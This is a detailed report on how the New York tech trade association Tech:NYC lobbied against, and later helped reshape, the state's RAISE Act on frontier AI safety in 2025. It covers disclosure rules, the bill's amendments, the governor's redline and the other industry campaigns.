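# Tech:NYC's lobbying against New York's RAISE Act in 2025

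## Tech:NYC, its members and what New York's lobbying filings disclose

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, which the law defines by the computing power or money used to train them. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after she and its sponsors agreed to rewrite much of it. Tech:NYC, a trade association of technology companies in New York City, opposed the version that the legislature passed. After the session, Tech:NYC (2025) warned that this and several other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC thanked Hochul and welcomed a law that now largely matched California's.

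How far the association brought about that turn is hard to establish, partly because New York's disclosure rules are kind to trade associations.

### Members, board and money

Fred Wilson, co-founder of the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures, and Tim Armstrong, then chief executive of AOL, launched Tech:NYC in 2016 and co-chaired it. Julie Samuels, who had been running the national technology advocacy group Engine, took charge of daily operations and was still president and chief executive in 2025. *New York Tech Companies Are Getting a New Lobby Organization* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) listed Google, Facebook, Bloomberg, Uber, Airbnb and eBay among the supporting companies. Some had pressing reasons to want a lobby, since Uber had been fighting Mayor Bill de Blasio over limits on its growth and Airbnb was at odds with the state attorney general over illegal rentals. Under the original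 plan, companies paid fees based on their number of employees, while venture firms and individual investors paid a flat fee.

Tech:NYC's *Who We Are* says the group has hundreds of members. Its leadership page in December 2025 listed about 70 people, three of whom work for large AI developers. They are William Floyd, who heads Google's state and local government affairs in the United States; Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product; and Christopher Sharrock, a Microsoft vice president who deals with the United Nations and other international organisations. Floyd is the only one of the three whose job includes dealing with state governments. The page also listed someone from Adobe. Most of the others are founders of start-ups or partners in venture capital firms, with a few people from older companies such as Goldman Sachs and Accenture.

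Only five people on that long list sit on Tech:NYC's legal board. The association's tax return for 2024 names Wilson, Samuels, Kevin Ryan, Eli Polanco and Reshma Saujani as its voting directors, and the leadership page identifies Wilson as chair and the other four as the executive committee. ProPublica's *Technyc Inc*, a collection of the association's returns, lists Floyd, a former voting director, among eight directors who left in 2023. So no AI developer had a vote on the legal board in 2024. The association's full members choose that board, with one vote each. The presence of a Google executive on the leadership page is good evidence that Google is a member and that Tech:NYC listens to it, but rather weak evidence that Google controls the association.

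Amazon was also a member in 2025, since it was among the 24 member companies that Tech:NYC took to Albany, the state capital, that May. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a member by 2026, when Tech:NYC named it in that year's delegation, but this does not show whether it was a member in 2025. OpenAI does not appear on the leadership page or among the companies that Tech:NYC named from either trip, but it may still have been a member, because the association named only a handful of participants each time.

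Tech:NYC is small for a group with such members. Its revenue was $3,907,001 in 2024, the latest year in ProPublica's collection, up from $2,015,884 in 2023. Siviq, a site that breaks down nonprofits' tax data, lists $1,749,435 in membership dues for 2024, or 45% of revenue, and $1,236,550 labeled "Empire AI", the name of Hochul's consortium for AI computing at New York research universities. The return does not show who paid that second sum or for what work.

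The same return reports $1,075,635 in lobbying and political costs for 2024. It also lists $921,598 in fees to the consultancy SKDK for public affairs strategy and $168,000 to Stu Loeser & Co. for media strategy. Tech:NYC was working that year on e-bike safety, cryptocurrency, rideshare pricing, data privacy and many other issues. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, did not introduce the bill until after the year had ended, so these sums are not the budget of the campaign against it.

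Associations have to tell members what part of their dues goes to lobbying, because members cannot deduct that part from their taxes. Tech:NYC told its members that this part was $157,449 for 2024, far below the actual cost of its lobbying, and the return carries $970,701 forward into the following year. The amount carried forward is a tax adjustment for money Tech:NYC had already spent, not a reserve for 2025.

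### What the state makes lobbyists report

Lobbyists in New York must register every two years with the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government, the state's ethics regulator, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *New York Lobbyists and Their Clients to Face Higher Regulatory Fees* (2026). This applies to firms that lobby for hire and to organisations that lobby on their own behalf. A registered lobbyist who expects to earn or spend more than $5,000 on lobbying in a year must also file a report every two months.

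Counsel Stack's *§ 1-h. Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists* reproduces the rule from the state's Lobbying Act. Each report must contain:

- the names of the lobbyist and the client
- the general subjects of the lobbying and the numbers of any bills
- the person, organisation or legislative body that the lobbyist approached
- the lobbyist's pay and expenses, with details of any expense above $75

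Each report is due on the 15th of the month after its period ends. The May–June 2025 report covers the RAISE Act's passage, and the November–December report, due on 15 January 2026, covers the last talks before Hochul signed it.

Lobbying reports can be quite exact about which officials were lobbied. Justia's *Section 943.11*, the regulation that sets out the detailed rules, gives the example of a lobbyist who meets one senator and also sends a memo to every member of a committee. The report must name both the senator and the committee. The rules are looser for staff, so a lobbyist who meets a tax official below the level of commissioner need only report a meeting with a staff member of that unit. If filers treat the governor's office the same way, a conversation with one of Hochul's aides may appear in the record without the aide's name.

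Clients file separately from lobbyists. Under Counsel Stack's *§ 1-j. Semi-annual reports*, anyone who retains a lobbyist and expects to spend more than $5,000 in the year must report in July and January. The client must name each lobbyist it used and that lobbyist's pay, list the bills and officials again, and disclose certain business relationships with state officials and legislators. A trade association that employs its own lobbyists and also hires outside firms can therefore appear in the records as both a lobbyist and a client, so adding up the two sets of reports risks counting the same money twice.

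These filings are public, and the state also releases them as data going back to 2019. According to the description of the *Lobbyist Bi-Monthly Reports* (2023) dataset, they are detailed enough to make "clear to the public exactly what and who was being lobbied". They are fairly clear about who was lobbied but less clear about what, because they omit the lobbyist's position. Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists' Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026) points out that New York does not require lobbyists to disclose whether they support or oppose a bill. The 2025 forms didn't require it either, so a company that wanted the RAISE Act to pass would have filed the same entry as one that wanted it to fail. The watchdog group was arguing for a bill to change the rule, which was before an Assembly committee in late May 2026 according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9557B*.

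The reports also don't show how much a lobbyist was paid to work on each bill. They give the lobbyist's total pay for the period and a list of bills, and the law doesn't require the filer to divide the pay among them. If a firm earned $20,000 from a client in May and June and listed ten bills, including the RAISE Act, its pay for work on the RAISE Act could be almost all of the $20,000 or only the amount for a single phone call. Any total for "spending on the RAISE Act" built from such reports is the total pay of lobbyists who listed the bill, which may include pay for work on other bills.

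The Lobbying Act requires some organisations that lobby for themselves, or hire others to, to name each source that gave more than $2,500 towards the lobbying. The rule applies if the organisation spent over $15,000 on lobbying in a year and lobbying in New York made up at least 3% of its total spending. Tech:NYC very probably meets both conditions, as its 2024 return puts lobbying and political costs at about 31% of all spending. But the rule exempts "membership dues, fees, or assessments", and the exemption is still in the New York State Senate's online edition of the law.

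For a trade association, the exemption removes most of what the rule would otherwise reveal. If Google pays a lobbyist to work on a bill, the report names Google, but if Google pays dues to Tech:NYC and Tech:NYC pays the lobbyist, the report names only Tech:NYC and doesn't show Google's share of the cost. The federal return doesn't show it either, since it gives the dues as a single sum. The rule would cover other income, such as sponsorships, if Tech:NYC used it for lobbying. None of this is improper, but even a complete set of Tech:NYC's filings could not show which members paid for its work on the RAISE Act.

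### The entries for 2025

Tech:NYC's entries for 2025 could not be obtained, so the sums it reported, the bill numbers it listed, the officials it named and the outside firms it hired are unknown here. The 2024 tax figures are no basis for an estimate. Tech:NYC's staff included a director of government relations, Alex Spyropoulos, so at least some of the work was in-house.

The best lead on an outside firm lobbying for Tech:NYC dates from 2022 and 2023. City & State's *Top 60 New York State Lobbyists 2022* (2022) listed both Tech:NYC and Google among the notable clients of Bolton-St. Johns, one of the state's three highest-paid lobbying firms, and the magazine's *Who are the top lobbyists in New York?* (2023) listed Tech:NYC again. The firm's entries in *The 2025 Top 50 New York Lobbyists* (2025) and *The 2026 Top 50 New York Lobbyists* (2026), which ranks firms by their 2025 earnings, include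 Google but not Tech:NYC. Each entry names only five or so clients from what must be a much longer list, so Tech:NYC may have left the firm or may just have been omitted. The 2026 ranking also lists Microsoft as a client of the Parkside Group and Amazon as a client of the MirRam Group. Tech:NYC's largest members therefore had their own lobbyists and did not depend on the association to reach Albany.

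Those companies' filings disclose more. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found from the commission's data that several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy since 2023. Its companion piece, *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, a month after the legislature had voted. By then only the governor was left to persuade about that year's bill, but the date alone does not show what Anthropic wanted from her.

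State records can also include the contracts between lobbying firms and their clients. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published by the news site Transformer, drew on such records to describe the agreements of another opponent, the American Innovators Network.

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' press release on the signing, describes the law as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". That is plausible for the companies' lobbying as a whole. Lobbying spending in New York reached a record $384.8 million in 2025, as City & State (2026) reported from the commission's annual report, and the biggest spender accounted for $3.6 million of it. But the amount spent on the RAISE Act alone cannot be calculated from the filings, and no part of the sponsors' "millions" can be assigned to Tech:NYC.

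### How a passed bill reaches the governor

Both houses of New York's legislature must pass the same text, which the legislature then sends to the governor, often months later. The RAISE Act passed in June, and Hochul had still not decided on it in early December. Formally, she could only sign or veto it, because a New York governor cannot edit an ordinary bill.

In practice, governors routinely edit bills. The governor's lawyers send the sponsors a redline, a copy of the bill marked with the changes the governor wants, and the two sides negotiate knowing that the governor could veto the bill. If they agree, the governor signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature enacts the agreed changes early in the next session. Lawyers call the second bill a chapter amendment because every signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of the year's laws, and the second bill amends that chapter.

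Hochul had used this power before, on a bill the legislature passed in 2023 to create a public database of the owners of limited liability companies. Mid-Hudson News' *Governor fails to provide LLC info to public* (2023) reported that the changes she made before signing kept the database but restricted it to state and local governments, which some lawmakers thought made it useless. In her signing memo for the RAISE Act, Hochul referred to an agreement with the legislature "to make certain clarifications". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which reproduced the memo, described it as an agreement to amend the act substantially.

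Influence is hard to trace at this stage. A lobbyist who worked on the redline in November would report the same bill number as in June and name the governor's office as the target, but would not have to disclose which clauses the client wanted removed.

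## The bill in the legislature, up to June 2025

Alex Bores, a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the Assembly, worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade before running for office in 2022. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had spent almost five years at the data company Palantir, worked at a couple of start-ups and earned a master's degree in computer science. Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat from Brooklyn, sponsored the bill in the Senate. He had already won a fight with social media companies over a law to protect children online.

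In October 2025, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision, Bores told Transformer that the bill was a response to AI companies' failure to live up to the spirit of safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. In about autumn 2024, he gave an early draft to the top companies the bill would affect, and he gave them a second draft that December. He said that some groups engaged with the drafts in detail, while others sent no comments and later became some of the loudest opponents. He singled out venture capital groups in California. This is one side's account, and his complaint was not about Tech:NYC.

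Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes followed on 27 March. The first version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was tougher than the text that passed. It required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and protected employees who reported dangers. It also set fines as a share of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, up to 5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones.

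### The lobby day and the coalition letter

The March text was still current in May, when Tech:NYC took 24 member companies to Albany for its annual lobby day, its largest up to then. The delegation held 34 meetings with legislators and their staff. Tech:NYC named six of the legislators, including Bores and Gounardes. The delegation also met Albert Pulido, Hochul's deputy secretary for finance and technology, and Bella Satra, an assistant counsel to Hochul. Tech:NYC said only that this meeting was about how to foster the technology industry. Satra's job is of some interest because of the redlines, but in May there was not yet a passed bill to negotiate.

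AI regulation was one of several topics. Tech:NYC listed data privacy and AI literacy as priorities and added that the group had "discussed next steps on a sensible approach to AI regulation". Its account doesn't mention the RAISE Act. Someone probably raised the bill with its two sponsors, but that is a guess. The meetings didn't visibly reduce support for the bill. Three of the other four legislators that Tech:NYC named are listed as co-sponsors on the bill's final prints: Nily Rozic and Emerita Torres in the Assembly, and Brad Hoylman-Sigal in the Senate.

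Other groups attacked the bill by name. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* is a letter to the leaders of both parties in both houses, signed by eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, and by one policy expert on his own behalf. The signatories objected to the annual audits, to the fines based on computing costs, and to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. They also warned that developers might need official approval before releasing a model, which no version of the bill required.

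Tech:NYC did not sign the letter. The coalition cites a Tech:NYC report for the claim that New York has more than 2,000 AI start-ups, but the report was public, so the citation doesn't show that Tech:NYC was involved. One signatory, Engine, is Samuels's former group, but she had left nine years earlier. The letter is good evidence of what the wider industry wanted, though it reveals very little about what Tech:NYC did.

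### The text that passed

The sponsors amended the bill on 3 June and again on 9 June, according to Open States' record of the bill, *S 6953* (2025). The second amendment produced the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both houses then passed.

The bill imposed duties only on "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations and whose final training run used computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices.

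Knowledge distillation uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing to produce it cost more than $5 million. The March version of the bill had no such minimum. Universities were exempt for academic research.

In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected the bill to apply to only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Google and Meta were members of Tech:NYC.

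The bill was about "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about in one of two ways. Either someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A large developer had to:

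- write a safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model, covering its protections, cybersecurity and testing, and publish it with redactions for matters such as trade secrets
- keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them
- put safeguards in place, and not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- report safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours

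Developers had to report some incidents even if nobody had been hurt. For example, they had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue.

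After the vote, WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* reported that developers' safety protocols would be subject to third-party review. The bill that passed had no such requirement. Earlier prints, including the New York State Senate's print of 3 June, required an audit, but the sponsors removed that requirement on 9 June, three days before the vote, along with the section protecting whistleblowers. Bores told MultiState that existing labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

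The maximum fines had changed on 3 June from a percentage of a developer's spending on computing (5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones) to flat amounts of $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same maximums for a developer that has spent $200 million. The change raised the maximums for developers that had spent less and lowered them for those that had spent more, so the largest developers gained most. For a company that had spent $2 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million.

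Before the vote, amendments had removed the provisions behind two of the coalition's main objections. The sponsors may have been responding to the letter, the companies' private comments, or colleagues whose votes they wanted, but the printed versions of the bill don't include reasons for the changes. No public evidence connects either change to Tech:NYC.

### The votes

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. The Senate voted first, approving it by 58 votes to 1 (New York State Senate, *Regular Session*, 2025). Jeremy Cooney of Rochester cast the only opposing vote, without explanation. Gounardes, the only senator to speak, told his colleagues that he was talking about the most expensive systems in development, not everyday chatbots, and that Anthropic's chief executive had just asked in the New York Times for government to require safety plans.

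The Assembly vote was less lopsided. Democrats backed the bill 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act*. That makes the total 119 to 22.

City & State's *Albany Agenda* (2025) reported that the bill passed despite intense last-minute lobbying by technology companies. The lobbying may have changed the text, but it did not come close to stopping the bill. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in favor. Letters are a poor measure of pressure, since one letter can carry nine signatures and a trade association can make its case in a meeting instead. San Francisco Public Press and Transformer both cite polling in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, though neither gives the wording of the question. Few voters can have known the bill's details, so the figure probably reflects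 support for AI safety rules in general.

### Tech:NYC's case, and how it fits the text

On 18 June, Samuels published her statement on the session. It covered "several bills", of which she named only the RAISE Act. She argued that the bills would impose heavy compliance burdens on businesses, especially start-ups and smaller companies, and would keep finance, advertising and medicine from adopting the latest AI. She told WRVO that the state should regulate particular uses of AI, and that her group would prefer a national standard but did not oppose state regulation as such.

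Gounardes answered that the bill did not apply to start-ups. In his press release, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), he stressed that it covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. When Anthropic criticised the bill, he said in TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Morgan Lewis, a law firm with no stake in the dispute, took a similar view in *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), writing that the thresholds would in theory leave start-ups and research organisations some room to innovate.

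A typical start-up was far from the threshold. Suppose a New York company sells software that reviews contracts for law firms. If it pays OpenAI or Google for access to a frontier model, the bill gives it no duties, because it has trained nothing. If it spends $6 million on computing to distill a frontier model into a smaller one of its own, it exceeds the $5 million minimum and has therefore trained a frontier model. But it still has no duties, because it is $94 million short of the spending that would make it a large developer. It would have to train 17 such models to become one.

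The same test protects a company that adapts another developer's open-weight model. The bill does not say clearly whether adapting a frontier model counts as training one, but this hardly matters for a company that has spent only a few million dollars.

The bill could have applied to start-ups in two cases. A company that bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model would have become its large developer, regardless of its own spending, though an ordinary license would not have had that effect. Some start-ups are also very rich. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue but may well be doing training runs on the scale the bill covered. The start-ups in both cases were very different from the small companies in Samuels's statement.

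The bill put no duties on banks, advertising agencies or hospitals for using AI. One reader of Zvi's post wondered whether it would cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million training specialised models and then had an intern distill a frontier model for a couple of hundred dollars. The final print would not have covered the fund, because the intern's model cost far too little to count, and spending on specialised models counted towards the bill's $100 million threshold only if they were frontier models themselves.

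Samuels may have had other bills in mind. MultiState lists four other AI bills that passed that month, one of which required advertisers to disclose when an ad featured a synthetic performer. Her point about advertising applies much better to that bill than to the RAISE Act.

A better argument against the bill was that it could indirectly harm start-ups and hospitals, which depend on models that large developers build. If a large developer could face a $30 million fine because the attorney general later judged a risk "unreasonable", it might release its models late in New York or not at all. It might also stop publishing weights, since it can't fix a model's safeguards once other people have copies. Small companies would then lose tools they rely on, even though they had no duties under the law. Other opponents made parts of this argument. R Street Institute and its co-signatories warned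 that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced AI in New York. On 10 June the AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of open-source developers, told legislative leaders that the bill's effect on frontier labs would undermine the state as a center of AI.

A late edit strengthened this argument. The 3 June print voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its customers. The final print dropped that clause, so developers would have had more freedom to pass some of their legal risk to the start-ups that used their models.

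Bores replied to TechCrunch that the burden was too light to drive anyone out of New York, which has the third-largest economy of any state. In the Assembly debate he noted that one opponent's memo had estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. That seems low, but even ten employees would cost very little next to a $100 million training run, so higher prices were not the main danger. Delay was a more serious one, and it depended on how the attorney general would interpret "unreasonable", which nobody could know in June.

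The sponsors returned to the point in August, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, said this proved it "was always a lie" that developers could not live with such rules. That goes too far, because the code is a way of complying with a European law that binds those companies anyway. Their agreement does show that large developers would accept broadly similar duties to stay in a big market, though New York is a much smaller one.

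Samuels was right that the bill regulated models instead of uses, and her example of a rule for AI in health care decisions is sensible. But rules of that kind cannot do this bill's job. A person trying to make a biological weapon will not follow rules on use, and only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it. Bores did not see a need to choose between the two approaches. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he sorted AI bills partly by whether they dealt with a specific use or with models in general, and that he had bills in many of his categories.

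Regulating AI by use is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Tech:NYC's case. A rule on AI in medical decisions would do less to spare start-ups and medicine than the RAISE Act, because it would apply to hospitals and the small companies that sell to them, while the RAISE Act applied to a handful of the richest companies in the world.

The two sides mostly agreed about a national standard. Bores told WRVO that AI policy should in many ways be federal, but that the federal government had not acted. He also knew how much the industry disliked rules that varied from state to state. For an earlier bill on who owns employees' inventions, he had copied California's rule exactly, and technology companies supported the bill even though it restricted them. In June 2025 he had no California law on frontier models to copy, because the state's governor had vetoed its first attempt, SB 1047, the year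 before.

The House of Representatives had just voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and a Senate committee had softened the ban so that states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving federal broadband money. Neither version would have set national safety requirements for frontier developers to replace New York's. Hochul had written to the Senate's leaders that month to oppose the House's ban and defend states' right to protect their citizens, but she had not said whether she would sign the RAISE Act.

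## Lobbying the governor, June to early December 2025

The bill's opponents turned to Hochul within a week of the vote. On 17 June, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two national trade groups that had signed the spring coalition letter, each called for a veto. Tech:NYC published its statement the next day. It did not use the word "veto", but Samuels wrote that the RAISE Act would do damage "if signed into law", which made her preference clear enough. She also called the session's bills well-intentioned and ended by offering to keep working with policymakers.

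The RAISE Act was one of several bills the industry wanted Hochul to block. Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) listed two others, one restricting the use of health data and one requiring warnings on platforms with "addictive" features. Opponents had some reason to hope she would block the RAISE Act. She had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025), and as of early August she hadn't said publicly what she would do with this bill.

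### From opposition to California's text

By December Tech:NYC had shifted to accepting a New York law on frontier models, as long as it resembled SB 53, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed on 29 September, and went no further. Gounardes and Bores also used the signing to support their position, arguing in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* that California had shown safeguards to be possible and that New York now had to act.

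It isn't clear when Tech:NYC began calling for the RAISE Act to resemble California's law more closely. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, wrote that a Tech:NYC representative had recently told The New York Times that the group wanted this, but he did not name her or date the Times report. His article appeared within about two days of 9 December, when Hochul sent out her redline, so the representative probably spoke before then.

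After the redline leaked, Samuels said in City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that Hochul and the sponsors had a chance to bring New York's rules into line with California's. In WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025), she called California's law workable and said New York should copy it. Because both statements followed the leak, they are better evidence that Tech:NYC liked Hochul's proposal than that it had asked for it.

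Samuels's position changed less than it appears to have. She had already said in June that she preferred a national standard and did not oppose state regulation as such, and no state then had a frontier model law for New York to copy. But she did become less ambitious for the state, which she had hoped would lead the world in AI governance with its own framework and, six months later, wanted to follow California.

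She told WSHU that matching laws would create "a de facto national standard", because every major technology company is in both states. But if they are all in California, SB 53 already applies to those that build frontier models, so a New York copy would add very little. Lapowsky, in the Transformer article *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, called such a copy largely redundant, except that New York's attorney general could also punish violations.

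If New York matched California's law, developers would avoid the RAISE Act's stricter terms, above all its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also gain a precedent, since a third state might find it harder to go further than two large Democratic ones had. Bores wanted New York to set the opposite precedent, and told WSHU that California's law was a good first step for states to build on.

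Uniform rules have some value of their own, because a developer under two laws has to track two definitions of a reportable incident and two deadlines, and can easily make mistakes. That is a good argument for shared wording, but it doesn't show that both laws should use the weaker wording.

According to WSHU, lobbyists for AI companies and the wider sector were also urging Hochul to drop the ban on risky releases, which they called vague. City & State reported that members of the industry had lobbied for California's law, SB 53, in place of the RAISE Act. A redline based on SB 53 therefore suited many people besides Samuels.

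### The talks with lawmakers

Tech:NYC's private position may have been more moderate than Hochul's. Sources who had reviewed the redline told Lapowsky that it went beyond what Tech:NYC had been pushing for. They said that Tech:NYC had indicated in negotiations with lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, but that the redline did not reflect those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

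Lapowsky does not identify the language. A reasonable guess is that it required less of developers than California's SB 53. That law protects whistleblowers, for example, while the sponsors had cut their own whistleblower section in June. By Dayen's account, the redline also required developers to submit risk assessments every three months, which the passed bill did not. But Tech:NYC may equally have liked a definition that its lawyers found clearer.

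The sources had a motive to say that the governor had gone further than the industry's own lobby. They thought the redline gutted the bill, and one saw little difference between signing it and a veto. Still, the claim is fairly specific, and Tech:NYC did not deny it when given the chance. If it is true, the association was bargaining over the wording with legislators, and Hochul's office did not simply adopt the association's proposals. Samuels's later praise for California's law is consistent with the claim, because she would have had little reason to complain about getting more than she asked for.

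### The fundraisers

Hochul was raising money for her November 2026 re-election while the bill awaited her decision, and people on both sides of the bill helped her. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant that drew prominent AI experts and software engineers and brought in nearly $250,000, according to The New York Times, as cited by San Francisco Public Press. The Public Press also summarised a later Times story about a trip to San Francisco, where Samuels and Ron Conway, a start-up investor who had opposed the bill for months, helped Hochul raise money.

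The San Francisco trip is harder to assess because San Francisco Public Press gives no date or sum for it and does not say whether Samuels, whom it identifies as the president of Tech:NYC, was helping on the association's behalf or her own. Dayen wrote that Conway and Tech:NYC had "held recent fundraisers" for Hochul, which would make the association a host, a larger role than helping her find donors. Neither account settles the capacity in which Samuels acted, so it is safer to say only that she helped.

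Hochul's campaign filings may not settle the question either. Bragg and Garber (2026) reported in *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds* that when she declined to join the state's new public matching funds program, she also avoided a rule on disclosing fundraisers.

Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". Nothing on the public record disproves this. Dayen's anonymous sources speculated that Hochul delayed acting on the bill so that she could collect donations from both sides, but New York governors often leave bills until December.

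The Bores fundraiser also makes it harder to explain Hochul's position by donations alone. Supporters of the bill helped to raise nearly $250,000, yet two months later she proposed to strike out the whole text. Without a figure for the San Francisco trip, it is unclear whether the other side raised more. The trip does show that Samuels was close enough to Hochul to help with her re-election campaign in a year when Tech:NYC was lobbying over the bill, though Bores had similar access.

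### A veto letter on a different bill

It is unclear whether Tech:NYC formally asked for a veto of the RAISE Act. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reported on 30 June that the group had "strongly urged" one, but the article cites no letter and may paraphrase the statement of 18 June. No veto letter from Tech:NYC on the bill has surfaced.

Tech:NYC took the lead against another bill, which restricted what businesses could do with information about people's health. CCIA's *Request for Veto of S.929/A.2141 (NY Health Information Privacy Act)* (2025), a letter to Hochul dated 1 December, lists Tech:NYC first among its 46 signatories. They objected that the bill defined health information so broadly that it could cover purchases of deodorant or toilet paper. It also protected anyone physically present in New York, including commuters from New Jersey, so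 companies might have to track people's locations to know whether the law applied. Much of the letter compares the bill with milder laws elsewhere, particularly Connecticut's, an argument similar to the one Samuels was making for SB 53.

Hochul vetoed the health bill. On 19 December, the day she signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) said she had "made the right call".

NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association signed both this letter and the spring letter against the RAISE Act. So Tech:NYC was willing to join them in publicly asking Hochul for a veto, but apparently not of the RAISE Act.

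This may be partly because the health bill affected banks, insurers, grocers and carmakers, so a broad coalition was easy to assemble, while the RAISE Act affected a handful of AI developers. Tactics probably mattered too. Transformer reported in October that insiders thought an outright veto was unlikely now that California had a law. By December Tech:NYC wanted Hochul to sign a version of the RAISE Act modeled on California's law, and asking for a veto would have undercut that.

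None of this rules out a private letter. The health coalition said that many of its members had submitted "detailed analyses and redlines" on that bill, and it knew enough about the proposed chapter amendments to reject them. Trade groups evidently send Albany many documents that they don't publish, and Tech:NYC may have done so on the RAISE Act.

### The louder campaigns

Other opponents' lobbying is much better documented. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) argued for NetChoice that the bill would contribute to a patchwork of state laws, relied on vague standards such as "unreasonable risk", and blamed developers for other people's crimes. He wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. That is true, but governments do make carmakers fit seatbelts, which is closer to requiring developers to write and follow a safety plan. Gounardes also used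 the seatbelt comparison to defend the bill, telling City & State that it was like putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini.

Hedger's most distinctive argument was that making developers describe how they would reduce the risk of harm unconstitutionally compels speech. He cited a 2024 federal appeals court decision in a case between NetChoice and California over another law. If that argument works against the RAISE Act, it probably also works against California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans too. NetChoice's own reasoning would therefore have made it hard for the group to accept a copy of California's law, a difficulty Tech:NYC did not have.

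CCIA (2025) focused on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It said the bill would ban "standard safeguards" and remove the legal protections that developers use to manage the risk of misuse by others. CCIA was probably referring to the clause that voided contract terms shifting liability to customers. If so, it was objecting to an earlier version of the bill, because the sponsors had dropped that clause eight days before. National Law Review was still repeating the objection at the end of June.

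In mid-November NetChoice was still pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was also still pressing her to reject it. Transformer found that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms for work in Albany and across the state in 2025. One of the firms, J Strategies, planned to recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and to organise petitions and social media campaigns.

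The network also advertised directly to voters. By early October it had spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, and the ads had been shown more than 6 million times. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads between June and early August, some of which supplied a form letter to send to the governor. The lobbying contracts and some of the advertising also covered other New York bills, so the total includes spending on those bills. San Francisco Public Press dates the network's $100,000 or more in digital advertising to the weeks before Hochul's December deadline, but Transformer had already reported that sum in October. The network's text messages to New Yorkers were part of the later push.

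The AI Alliance, which had written to legislators in June on behalf of open-source developers, ran a smaller campaign. It spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads that may have reached more than two million people, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). The alliance includes universities as well as companies.

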